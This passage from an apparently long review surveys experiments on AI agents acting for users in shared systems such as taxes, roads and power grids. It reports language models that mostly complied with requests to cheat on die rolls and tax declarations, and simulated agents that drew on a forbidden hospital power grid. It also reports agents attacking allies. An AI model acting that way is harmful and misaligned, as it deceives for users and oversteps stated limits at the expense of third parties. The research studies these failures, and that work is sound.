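A second task was closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 percent of the declared amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. The agents who received requests to declare nothing responded as follows, according to a figure in Köbis and colleagues' manuscript:

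| Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 4% | 61% |

Human agents were no more likely than GPT-4 to be completely honest, but they were more likely to hide only part of the income, which left the Red Cross with some of its money. People who carry out selfish orders half-heartedly may therefore protect third parties, and that protection disappears when a more obedient agent replaces them.

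Köbis and colleagues also tested whether a warning would stop language models from cheating. Without one, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent. They tried a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban ("you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances"). They put each message in the system prompt, where developers write instructions that users do not see, or at the end of the user's message.

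GPT-4 usually became honest after any of the six warnings. The three newer models usually kept cheating unless the ban came at the end of the user's message. Warnings worked better in the tax task, where any of the three made every model except Llama mostly honest if it came at the end of the user's message. The specific reminder had no clear effect in the system prompt.

The most effective warning was in the one place where a user who wanted to cheat could leave it out, so adding a sentence to an agent's instructions is not a reliable way to set limits. A reliable limit would have to be in the system prompt or outside the model. A separate check on the agent's actions, like Watson and colleagues' superego, does not depend on the agent following its instructions.

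All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. The findings about people are less likely to be out of date, because they concern how users behave when a machine will do what they ask.

### Who paid for the cheating

In the die-roll task, the cost of cheating fell on the researchers, who lost at most 25 cents per participant. Many people may not think that taking money from a research budget harms anyone. The tax task is more informative because the Red Cross lost money, and participants rated their support for the charity at an average of 5.7 out of 7.

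Even so, people were not much more honest when there was a sympathetic victim. In the tax task, 1,083 of the 1,390 instructions (78 percent) were to declare all income, while about 75 percent of instructions in the die-roll task were honest. The tasks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the victim. This time, participants also asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from people, intending the machine to declare 82.9 percent of their income and the human 85 percent.

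Choosing a selfish setting in a shared system usually doesn't involve lying. A household whose agent charges the car at six in the evening breaks no rule and may not feel guilty. If it doesn't, a clearer control would discourage selfishness less than it did in the experiments, because a vague control would be sparing people less guilt. But people may be willing to give up a few minutes or pence for their neighbours when nobody is paying them to be selfish.

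The experiments also leave out how users affect one another. One participant's cheating did not reduce what the others could earn or give them a reason to cheat too, and Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no social component. On a crowded road, drivers notice when someone cuts in and may choose a more aggressive profile themselves.

Delegation alone may not provoke such a response. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, some participants interacted with a language model because another person had delegated a decision to it, and others because the model had taken over at random. The two groups were about equally generous, scoring 0.53 and 0.55 respectively on an index of prosocial behaviour. People who resent an aggressive agent may therefore be reacting to what it does rather than to its owner's decision to use one.

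### When the user shares the loss

In some experiments, people who delegated became more cooperative. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) put participants in groups of six and gave each person 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reached 120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90 percent chance that they would all lose everything.

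Some participants chose one of five ready-made agents to play for them. Three each always gave a fixed amount (0, 2 or 4), one gave only when the others had not given too much, and one gave only when the others had given enough. Other participants programmed an agent themselves, choosing its first contribution and how it should respond to the rest of the group. None of these participants could change their agent after the game began.

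| Who played | Groups | Share that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 66.7% |
| Six ready-made agents | 15 | 87% |
| Six agents programmed by their users | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues think agents helped by committing people to a plan. A human player who sees others giving nothing may feel betrayed and stop giving, while an agent keeps following its instructions. Only 8.3 percent of the people who programmed an agent made it give nothing throughout.

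These samples are small. If delegation had no effect, all-agent groups would still outperform all-human groups by at least this much about one time in six by chance. The results for human groups also came from an earlier experiment. Payoffs varied more when agents played, so some people paid more than their share toward the group's success.

The main difference from Köbis and colleagues' experiments is that selfish users could hurt themselves. Suppose the other five players each give 20 units, for a total of 100. A player who also gives 20 brings the fund to 120 and keeps the remaining 20. A player who gives nothing has a 10 percent chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. So if the others give their fair share, doing the same is the best choice even for someone with w = 0. In the tax task, cheating always left the cheater with more money, and the whole loss fell on the Red Cross.

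A larger follow-up experiment supports this explanation, though it changed several things at once. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports on 115 groups of four with a target of 80 units and only a 50 percent chance of losing everything if they missed it. If the other players gave their fair share, a player now ended up with 20 units on average by giving either a fair share or nothing. This time, 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves reached the target in the first game, compared with 42 of the 71 that used agents.

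Agents contributed in more rounds than human players did, and their owners were not more selfish. But groups with agents often gave too much or too little in total because nobody could adjust the contributions near the end. Success rates did not differ significantly when players could choose from three amounts, but with five, 91 percent of the groups that played for themselves succeeded, compared with about half of those that used agents.

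Agents may still have helped people keep cooperating after a failure. When Terrucha and colleagues unexpectedly gave the groups a second game, people who used agents and whose groups had failed contributed more than before. Groups that had played for themselves and failed gave less in the second game than groups that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who delegate may see a low contribution as a mistake in someone's program, or may decide more calmly because they choose in advance.

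These results give some reason to trust users when a breakdown would hurt everyone, such as a blackout across all the homes on a power line, but much less when the harm falls on outsiders, such as people who live beside a motorway but do not drive. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the effect of delegation on cooperation and honesty as an open question.

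Roads and grids will have both people and agents for some time, and the groups of three people and three agents did hardly better than groups of people alone. In the mixed groups that failed, 80 percent of the human players believed humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed slightly more. Users who choose considerate settings may get little credit for it if other people assume agents are selfish.

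### Whether considerate users would last

Even if many people start with considerate settings, they may not keep them. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) use a mathematical model to study what happens when people can choose an agent that is unable to act selfishly. The model contains no data on real users, and the numbers in its example are illustrative.

People meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each person either cooperates or takes advantage of the other, which is called defecting. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. In the example, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

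There are two types of people, and nobody can tell them apart. Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they always defect. Conditional cooperators get extra satisfaction, b = 3, when both sides cooperate. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they could get by defecting against a cooperative partner. They still don't want to cooperate with someone who defects.

Suppose a conditional cooperator thinks the other person will cooperate with probability q. Her expected results are:

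cooperating: q(R + b) + (1 − q)S

defecting: qT + (1 − q)P

Cooperating is at least as good if

q(R + b − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S),

which gives

q ≥ (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S).

With the example's numbers, this is 1 / (3 + 3 − 5 + 1 − 0) = 1/2. Selfish people never cooperate, so q cannot exceed the share of conditional cooperators in the population. If conditional cooperators make up 40 percent, q is at most 0.4, which is below 1/2, so everyone defects, including the 40 percent who would like to cooperate.

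### Why the moral AI helps and then dies out

Suppose everyone chooses between two agents, a "moral AI" that can only cooperate and an unconstrained one that can cooperate or defect. Each person sees which agent the other has before acting. Selfish people choose the unconstrained agent because they want to be able to defect. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI knows that it will cooperate, so she cooperates as well.

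The first person to adopt the moral AI gains 5 whenever she meets a conditional cooperator, because they both cooperate, which is worth 6 to her, instead of both defecting, which is worth 1. She loses 1 whenever she meets a selfish person, who takes advantage of her. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, she benefits on average from adopting it when 5x is greater than 1 − x, which means x is above 1/6. In general, the cutoff is (P − S) / (R + b − S). The moral AI can therefore produce cooperation when conditional cooperators make up between a sixth and half of the population, where everyone would defect without it.

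Not all conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI. One who keeps the unconstrained agent can still cooperate with everybody who has a moral AI, without exposing herself to selfish people. As more people adopt, adopting makes a difference in fewer encounters, until the gains and losses balance. At x = 0.4, this happens when 70 percent of conditional cooperators have adopted.

Everyone is better off on average at this point, but selfish people benefit most. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more, not counting the extra satisfaction, slowly becomes more common. Their formulas give these average earnings:

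| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them with the moral AI | Their average earnings | Selfish people's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As the share of conditional cooperators falls, the population moves down the table. With fewer of them to meet, the moral AI becomes less useful, and fewer people want it. By the time their share has fallen to a sixth, nobody uses it and everyone defects again. Without the moral AI, nobody would have cooperated, but both types would have earned 1 throughout and conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40 percent of the population.

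The assumption about what spreads is the weakest part of the argument. People sometimes copy those who do better, but upbringing, law and social pressure also affect how much they care about others. The model does not show whether the decline would take months or generations. Because the moral AI always cooperates, the model also does not cover agents that give moderate weight to other people's costs or stop cooperating with those who exploit them.

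### Hidden settings, leaks and refusals

Ao and Wu also consider cases where people cannot always see which agent the other person has. A moral AI that nobody notices still exposes its user to exploitation but does not lead anyone else to cooperate, so fewer people want it. If each person sees the other's agent only half the time, the cutoff in the example rises from 1/6 to 1/3. Adoption ends sooner, which leaves more conditional cooperators in the population. Greater transparency makes the moral AI more useful at first but allows the number of conditional cooperators to fall further.

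A slightly unreliable constraint has the opposite effect. Suppose the moral AI fails to bind its user 10 percent of the time. Other conditional cooperators still trust it enough to cooperate, and its user can occasionally defect against a selfish person instead of being exploited. This makes the moral AI a little more attractive, so the cutoff falls to about 15.5 percent and the decline continues slightly longer. The result holds only for small failure rates, because a constraint that failed most of the time would give nobody a reason to cooperate.

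Letting people refuse partners can stop the decline. If people with a moral AI refuse everyone with an unconstrained agent, selfish people do better by adopting the moral AI too. Both types then cooperate and earn 3, so neither becomes more common. But the same model also has equilibria in which selfish people still earn more, and Ao and Wu do not predict which equilibrium a population would reach.

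A company can refuse to trade with an agent that will not commit to honesty, and a software project can reject code from agents it does not trust. But a driver cannot refuse to share the road with a car in Mad Max mode, and a household cannot choose who else is on its power line. Where refusal is impractical, requiring everyone to use the moral AI would have the same effect in the model as universal refusal of unconstrained agents, since everyone would cooperate and earn 3. Ao and Wu do not analyse such a rule, but this result follows from their payoffs if nobody can secretly switch the constraint off.

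## What simulations of language-model agents show

Surveys and paid experiments can show which settings people choose, but not what happens when many agents act on those settings for weeks. In a simulation, researchers can change the agents' values, keep everything else the same, and see who is harmed.

### A town with different values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, varied the values of agents in CIVA, a simulated town of 25 agents that all run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used ten values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified across cultures: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. For each value, they ran one version of the town in which a paragraph in every agent's prompt embraced the value, and another in which the paragraph rejected it. An agent that rejects benevolence,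 for example, acts "with indifference toward others' needs". They ran each version three times and compared it with a town whose agents had no such paragraph.

Every agent in this town starts with seven to nine units of resources, uses about one a day, and dies when it runs out. Agents earn more by working in one of three factories, each of which divides its output equally among its workers. At full efficiency, the factories together produce 25 units a day, about enough for 25 agents. Agents can also talk, give each other resources, merge factories, create new residents, or attack. A successful attack kills the victim and transfers its resources to the attacker, while a failed one has no effect.

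Towns whose agents rejected benevolence or security collapsed quickly. When agents embraced power or stimulation, the population stayed low. When agents rejected tradition, the population boomed briefly and then settled. Some values, such as conformity, had little effect.

The instructions shifted some values more than others. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6, GPT-4o scored 5.5 for benevolence without any instruction. Telling it to embrace benevolence raised the score to 5.9, while telling it to reject benevolence lowered the score to 1.2. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the harm users could do by overriding a considerate default than of the good they could do by strengthening it. Zhang and colleagues warn that prompted values bias behaviour only temporarily, and that changing one value may shift others.

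Schwartz defines benevolence as concern for people one deals with often, and places concern for everyone under universalism. Residents of such a small town meet constantly, so the result probably applies better to neighbours who share a power line than to strangers on a motorway.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many residents a town could lose before it collapsed. The margin was 19.0 residents for ordinary agents, 5.4 when about half the agents rejected benevolence, and 21.4 when half rejected tradition. An instruction that sounds considerate can also make a town more fragile. When half the agents were told to reject power, which meant valuing equality and fairness, the margin fell to 11.2. In one such town, agents enforced equality so strictly that they had little incentive to expand.

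Personal settings seem easier to defend if a few selfish agents cannot cause most of the harm. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this by giving each instruction to 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the agents in towns of 15. The average population dropped abruptly once about a quarter of the agents rejected benevolence. It fell close to zero when somewhere between half and three quarters of them embraced power.

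These thresholds are rough. The average population was nearly twice as high when every agent embraced benevolence as when three quarters did, even though the remaining quarter were ordinary GPT-4o agents, which already score 5.5. With only three runs at each level, some of the difference may be chance. The general pattern is more robust, since a Mistral model gave similar results and a town of 100 agents grew with benevolence and declined without it.

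Logs from one town without benevolence show how the harm could come about. An agent gave another a unit of resources to strengthen their alliance, then later attacked it with the message "Sorry, it's just business." The rules made attacking tempting because an agent lost nothing if its attack failed, and nobody punished attackers. Few real shared systems allow such attacks. A fixed limit that blocked them might have protected residents whatever their neighbours valued, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one. They designed CIVA as a stress test and do not expect the same dynamics where resources are plentiful or institutions are strong.

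### Turning down selfishness

It is hard to translate a value such as benevolence into w, the weight on others. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, varied something much closer to it. Their agents were not language models but programs that learned from rewards over 50,000 rounds of a game. Leaving aside a separate adjustment for fairness, each agent tried to maximise

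α × its own reward + (1 − α) × the other agent's reward,

where α is a selfishness coefficient between 0 and 1. As with the ethical knob, only the ratio of the two weights matters, so w = (1 − α)/α. A coefficient of 0.9 corresponds to a w of about 0.11, and a coefficient of 0.1 to a w of 9.

In the game, two agents earn points by collecting apples, which grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns no points, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to the other. As α fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the agents cleaned more in total and shared the work more evenly. At extremely low values of α, though, both work and rewards were divided much less evenly.

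Agents trained to count both rewards equally still did not share the work. When Wei and colleagues trained pairs to maximise their average reward (equivalent to w = 1), one agent cleaned and the other benefited without cleaning in all ten runs. Selfish pairs ended up the same way. In a harder version of the game, pairs with α = 0.3 and a preference for equal rewards both cleaned in nine of ten runs. They earned a combined 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.18 for the w = 1 pairs and 0.12 for the selfish pairs. One likely reason is that an agent rewarded for the group's result has trouble learning which part of it came from its own actions.

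Altruistic or selfish settings affect language models less predictably than simple programmed agents. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), groups of agents with altruistic, selfish or mixed settings lived off a shared stock of fish. Altruistic groups of simple programmed agents kept the stock going longer when fish grew back slowly. But smaller language models often survived longer with selfish instructions, and altruistic groups of language models sometimes caught too little and starved.

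### Harm to people outside the game

The way a user describes a task can also affect how an agent treats others. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025), nine language models played a prisoner's dilemma and a game in which two players contribute to a shared fund. The models received no explicit goal, and their opponent either always cooperated or always acted selfishly. In the neutral versions, the models saw only the choices and payoffs. In the moral versions, the selfish choice meant breaking a contract with a business partner, violating users' privacy or damaging the environment.

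All nine models cooperated more in the moral versions, but by very different amounts. The table gives five of them. A payoff score of 100 means that the model always took the most profitable option available:

| Model | Cooperation, neutral | Cooperation, moral | Payoff, neutral | Payoff, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 67.7 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 79.8 | 32.3 |
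| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 66.3 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 99.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 100 | 91.5 |

The lower payoffs for good behaviour follow almost entirely from the design. Cooperating always earned less than acting selfishly against the same move by the opponent, so a model's two scores add up to roughly 100 in every row. The opponents also never changed their behaviour, so the figures cannot show whether considerate agents would gain from partners that reciprocate.

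All the models cooperated less when a low payoff could eliminate them from the game. Most cooperated more when selfishness would hurt their business partner than when it would hurt the environment, and least when it would violate users' privacy. This is worrying for third parties. However, the players were partners in the contract version and competitors in the other two, which Backmann and colleagues suggest may explain the difference.

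*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) made the harm to outsiders harder to overlook. Four copies of the same model had to survive for 13 turns, using one unit of power each turn. They could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at once from a power grid. The prompt warned that the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and that using it was forbidden and would directly harm people.

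Eleven models received the same neutral prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never used the grid, but some groups used it up to 36 times in a single simulation, even when they had enough power to survive without it. A user who never changes the settings may therefore affect strangers a great deal through their choice of model.

Mohammadi and Yavari then gave the agents a simulated sense of guilt. A counter rose each time an agent used the grid, and once it passed a threshold, the software added a description of guilt to the agent's next prompt. A similar counter tracked satisfaction after helpful acts. Together, the two counters reduced use of the grid by up to 54 percent. Even in the best case, changing the agents' motives left almost half of the violations in place, whereas a lock on the grid would have prevented all of them.

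The models in both experiments are now old, but the large differences between those models are still a reason to test each new one instead of assuming that a neutral prompt produces a neutral agent.

### Draining a shared reserve

Agents sometimes harm their own users along with everyone else. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, groups of language-model agents shared a renewable resource, and most groups failed to preserve it. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues investigated when such failures begin and whether the agents could have avoided them.

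Each group consisted of four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. Each agent represented a household with spare electricity by day and a need for it at night, and was instructed to keep its own service going. After using what they had stored, the four households still needed a combined 11 kWh each night. They could request electricity from a shared reserve, reduce their demand, or fall back on the utility grid. The prompt included a warning that drawing heavily on the reserve could reduce the group's future capacity, but no instruction to preserve the reserve or cooperate. The agents could not communicate with each other.

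The reserve refills each day by

r × S × (1 − S/K),

where S is the energy in it, K is its capacity and r is the rate of renewal. It refills fastest when it is half full, at a rate of rK/4, and an empty reserve does not refill at all unless the agents contribute. This resembles a fish population more than a real battery, but it allowed Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues to make energy scarcer by changing only r.

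They measured damage by the reserve gap, the average shortfall below the half-full level, counting nights above that level as zero. A gap of 0.4 means that the reserve was on average 40 percent below it. Each result is an average of ten runs of 24 rounds:

| Fastest refill per day | Demand divided by fastest refill | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
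| 11.00 kWh | 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The agents kept the reserve in good condition as long as it could replenish as much as they needed. When it could not, all three models overused it. At the highest level of scarcity, 29 of the 30 groups nearly emptied it. Each model's groups had to draw power from the utility grid at this level, at least 93 percent of it in the second half of the run.

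The agents could have prevented this by taking slightly less energy each night. The reserve began half full and, ignoring wear, would have stayed there if they had together taken 1.83 kWh less per night. That is less than half a kilowatt-hour per household, out of a nightly demand of 10 kWh. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what a planner would do if it counted the service of all four households. The planner's reserve gap was zero at every level of scarcity, which confirmed that the depletion was avoidable.

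Selfish settings appear to have caused this harm, but no group received instructions to care about the other households, so the experiment cannot show whether such instructions would have saved the reserve. A second calculation, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, suggests that selfishness was not the whole problem. It assumed that each household optimised only its own service and gave each round a fixed fraction of the previous round's weight. With a fraction of 0.95, these selfish households preserved the reserve. With 0.90, they drained it about as badly as the language models did, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 at the two levels of scarcity. An agent with w = 0 therefore had reason to preserve the reserve if it gave enough weight to its own later service.

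A higher reasoning setting might have helped the agents recognize this. At the highest level of scarcity, it cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no clear difference for the other two models.

In a group of four, each household bears roughly a quarter of the damage its own overuse does to the reserve. If 4,000 households shared a reserve, each would bear almost none of the damage it caused, and a selfish agent would gain very little by holding back, no matter how far ahead it planned. The argument for a higher w is therefore stronger in large systems than this experiment suggests.

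### A traffic jam that no agent wanted

Agents can also cause harm without a selfish setting. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini chose repeatedly between two identical roads. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of commuters on the chosen road, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. The researchers kept the agents' goal the same and changed only the message they all received each day.

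Trips averaged 64 minutes when the message named the road that had been less crowded the day before. Ezaki and colleagues then added a sentence to the message, warning that many drivers might see the same tip and switch to the named road. About 96 percent of the agents took the other road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. The jam lasted as long as the simulation ran, up to 100 rounds.

Suppose 47 agents are on one road and 3 on the other. An agent that leaves the crowded road cuts its trip from 95.2 to 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes. Each of the 46 agents it leaves behind saves 1.6 minutes, and each of the 3 it joins loses 1.6, so the others also save about 69 minutes in total. Both a selfish agent and an altruistic one should therefore switch, so no value of w explains the jam, and raising w would not clear it. The agents seem to have made the same wrong prediction about one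 another, and the warning made it worse.

Changing who receives the warning helped more. In groups of 20, trips averaged 71 minutes when every agent received the previous day's travel times and 95 minutes when every agent received the tip and warning. The average was 65 minutes when 5 agents received the tip and warning and the other 15 received the travel times. An operator could do this without changing anyone's settings.

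The size of the problem depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents also avoided the recommended road more after the warning, but their trips lengthened by only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively. GPT-5.4-mini did much better with reasoning on, with trips averaging 70 to 75 minutes. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, did worse at its default reasoning setting. Its agents crowded onto one road even without the warning, and their trips averaged 92 minutes.

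### People and agents on the same road

Most of these simulations use copies of one model with the same instructions. On real roads and grids, people will use agents from several companies with different settings, and some people will not use an agent at all. Ezaki and colleagues tested part of this by putting people and GPT-5.4-mini agents together in groups of 20. All groups received the tip and warning, and the people earned a bonus for shorter trips:

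| Agents in the group | People's average trip (minutes) | Agents' average trip (minutes) | Group average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | – | 62 |
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

In all-human groups, some people tended to follow the tip and others to avoid it, which may be why the traffic stayed balanced. In groups with 10 or 15 agents, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents, the group's average trip was 71 minutes, but people's trips were 16 minutes shorter than under an even split and the agents' trips were 20 minutes longer.

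If each agent had belonged to a commuter, the agents' users would have suffered most of the harm, whereas the usual worry is that third parties will. But this depends on other people being free to change roads. Someone who lived or worked on the crowded road would have been stuck in the agents' traffic.

Ezaki and colleagues gave every agent the same goal, so their mixed groups do not show what happens when considerate and selfish agents meet. CIVA did mix settings, but its measurements of population and stability cover the whole town, so they do not show whether considerate agents died sooner than selfish ones. Whether they did matters for the argument that free choice pushes even well-meaning users towards selfish settings, because users who see considerate agents doing badly can switch.

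*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to this situation by letting simulated users copy the agents that do best. The risk of a poor result for everyone grew as the number of agents increased and as the relative benefit of cooperating shrank. Experiments with only four agents may therefore make personal settings look safer than they would be on a grid with thousands of households.

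## Evidence from electricity demand response

Demand response means shifting or reducing electricity use in response to prices or requests, usually to lower peaks in demand. Peaks raise costs for everyone who shares a grid. Operators generally run the cheapest power stations first and start more expensive ones as demand grows, so a household that switches on its oven at the busiest hour can push up the price its neighbours pay. Power companies also have to build enough stations and cables for the few hours of highest demand, and their customers pay for that equipment all year.

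Most of the evidence on agents that schedule household electricity use comes from simulations, though some of them use real people's answers or schedules.

### Two households that want the same hours

*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) reduces the problem to two households. Each has an appliance that draws 5 kW for ten hours, and both want to start at the same time. Electricity costs 5 per kWh when their total demand is 5 kW or less, and 10 per kWh when it is higher. The inconvenience of each hour of delay counts as a cost of 30.

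If both start at their preferred time, each buys 50 kWh at the higher price and pays 500. If one waits ten hours, both buy at the lower price. The household that kept its time then pays 250, while the one that moved pays 250 for electricity and 300 in inconvenience. If both move to the same later slot, they are back at the higher price and both suffer the delay:

| | Neighbour keeps the preferred time | Neighbour moves |
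|---|---|---|
| Household keeps the preferred time | 500 (neighbour 500) | 250 (neighbour 550) |
| Household moves | 550 (neighbour 250) | 800 (neighbour 800) |

A selfish household keeps its preferred time whatever the other does, so both keep theirs and pay 1,000 in total, although they could have paid 800.

The value setting, w, determines whether an agent moves. Moving costs its user 50 and saves the neighbour 250, so the agent moves only if w is above 0.2. Below that, it stays, which saves its user 50 and costs the neighbour 250. The threshold is the same for shorter delays, because each hour costs the mover 5 (30 in inconvenience minus 25 saved on electricity) and saves the neighbour 25. But a higher w does not determine which household should move. If two agents with w = 0.3 each expect the other to stay, both move and each household pays 800.

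The example depends heavily on its pricing rule. Perera and colleagues apply the higher price to all demand once the total passes 5 kW. If the price of 10 applied only to demand above 5 kW, the households would pay 375 each if neither moved. Their total of 750 would be less than the 800 they pay when one moves, so there would be no dilemma.

This also affects who counts as a third party. Suppose the first 5 kW costs 5 per kWh to generate and the rest costs 10. Supplying both households at once then costs 750, and the other 250 they pay is extra profit for whoever sells the cheap power. An agent that gave the seller the same weight as the neighbour would not move, whatever the value of w, because the neighbour's saving would be the seller's loss. The case for moving is stronger where a peak forces a company to build new capacity, because construction uses real resources.

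### Taking turns, and who gains from it

Households face this choice every day, so they can take turns. Each then pays 550 one day and 250 the next, an average of 400, which even a selfish household prefers to 500. But whoever goes first pays the 550 immediately and has to hope that the other will reciprocate. Perera and colleagues show that going first is worthwhile only if another round is likely enough, which in the example means a chance above 0.2.

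Learning agents often fail to learn to take turns, even when doing so would benefit them. Perera and colleagues simulated two populations whose members gradually copied successful strategies. They used a higher cost of moving, which would raise the threshold for w, the chance of another round, to 0.5. Nearly everyone kept to the preferred time when w was 0.51, but more populations took turns when it was 0.95. In a fuller simulation of appliance scheduling, the most expensive day under six selfish agents cost more than twice as much as the most expensive day under a central planner.

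Perera and colleagues then added a bonus to the score that agents try to maximise. An agent receives it after giving up its best time and so lowering prices for others, but only if its own costs and everyone's costs are also below their recent averages. The agent can work this out from total demand and prices, without knowing its neighbours' habits. Unlike a simple weight on others, this setting rewards only cooperation that helps both sides. When both populations had the bonus, they learned to take turns even at 0.51, and costs fell by about 25 percent.

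When only one side had the bonus, both sides still paid less than if neither had it. Perera and colleagues conclude that people can safely adopt such agents before their neighbours do. However, the side without the bonus gained more when another round was less likely, because agents with the bonus were more likely to start by moving away.

The adopter can save much less than the non-adopter. If the adopter always takes the first inconvenient turn, the paper's formulas imply that at 0.51 the adopter saves less than 1 percent and the non-adopter saves 49 percent. At 0.95, they save 23 and 27 percent, respectively. These figures give more weight to earlier days because the game may end before the non-adopter takes its turn.

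Adopting is therefore slightly better than no cooperation, but a household whose neighbour has already adopted might do better still by refusing. At 0.51, it would save about 25 percent on average by adopting too, and up to 49 percent by not adopting. This resembles Ao and Wu's result, in which selfish people gained most from other people's moral AI. Here, at least, the considerate user does not end up worse off than before. All these results are theoretical or simulated, and the mixed-population result covers only pairs of households.

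### Households that choose their own weight

In *Appliance-level Flexible Scheduling for Socio-technical Smart Grid Optimization*, Fanitabasi and Pournaras (2019) let real people set the weights. They recruited 51 participants through several universities and gave them a phone app for four days in February 2018. Participants entered when they planned to use appliances such as ovens and washing machines, and how many minutes earlier or later they would accept running them. They also rated the statement "I would like to accept discomfort to make more efficient energy usage" from 0 to 4.

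Each participant's rating set a number, λ, for an agent that represented them in a simulation. The agent tried to minimise

(1 − λ) × unevenness of total demand + λ × its user's discomfort.

An agent with λ = 1 optimizes only for its user's comfort, and one with λ = 0 optimizes only for smooth demand. The average λ was 0.48. Because the smoothing term measures how uneven demand is, not what that unevenness costs anyone, this average does not mean that participants gave others about the same weight as themselves.

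About 10 percent of participants gave the lowest rating, 35 percent the second highest and 6 percent the highest. One list in the paper assigns weights to ratings so that the most willing participants would be the most selfish, but the reported average fits the more sensible order, in which they are the least selfish.

The agents then coordinated their users' schedules, with electricity use estimated from measurements in 20 British homes. Each agent could offer ten versions of its user's schedule. Fanitabasi and Pournaras varied which ten it offered, from those closest to the user's preferred times to those furthest away:

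| Schedules that agents offered | Unevenness of demand (first row = 100) | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| The least disruptive | 100 | 0.175 |
| Mostly less disruptive ones | 46 | 0.304 |
| An even spread | 47 | 0.216 |
| Mostly more disruptive ones | 41 | 0.137 |
| The most disruptive | 44 | 0.133 |

Unevenness is the variance of total demand over the day. Unfairness is the standard deviation of discomfort across users. Discomfort is 0 at a user's preferred time and 1 at the longest shift the user would accept.

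The range of options affected the variance more than the weights did. Changing every agent's λ from 0 to 1 raised the variance by at most 44 percent. With the participants' own weights, offering slightly more disruptive schedules cut it by more than half. A developer who decides which options an agent considers may therefore affect the neighbours more than the user who sets the agent's priorities does.

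More sacrifice did not always help the grid, as the most disruptive schedules produced slightly less even demand than the mix in the row above. They also had the lowest unfairness score, but only because nearly everyone's appliances ran about as far from the preferred time as their owners would accept. Higher values of λ reduced discomfort and, in all but the most disruptive case, spread it more evenly.

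The scheme was sensitive to people dropping out. Fanitabasi and Pournaras set λ to 1 for the least cooperative 30 percent of agents that still had some flexibility. This raised the variance by 62 percent when agents offered mostly less disruptive schedules. Those who remained still accepted inconvenient times, while the dropouts shared in any remaining benefit.

Shifting oven use reduced peaks the most, because ovens use a lot of power and their owners were fairly flexible about timing. But only 31 percent of participants would allow automated control of an oven, compared with 82 percent for a washing machine. Agents may therefore have the least control over the appliances where shifting use would help neighbours most.

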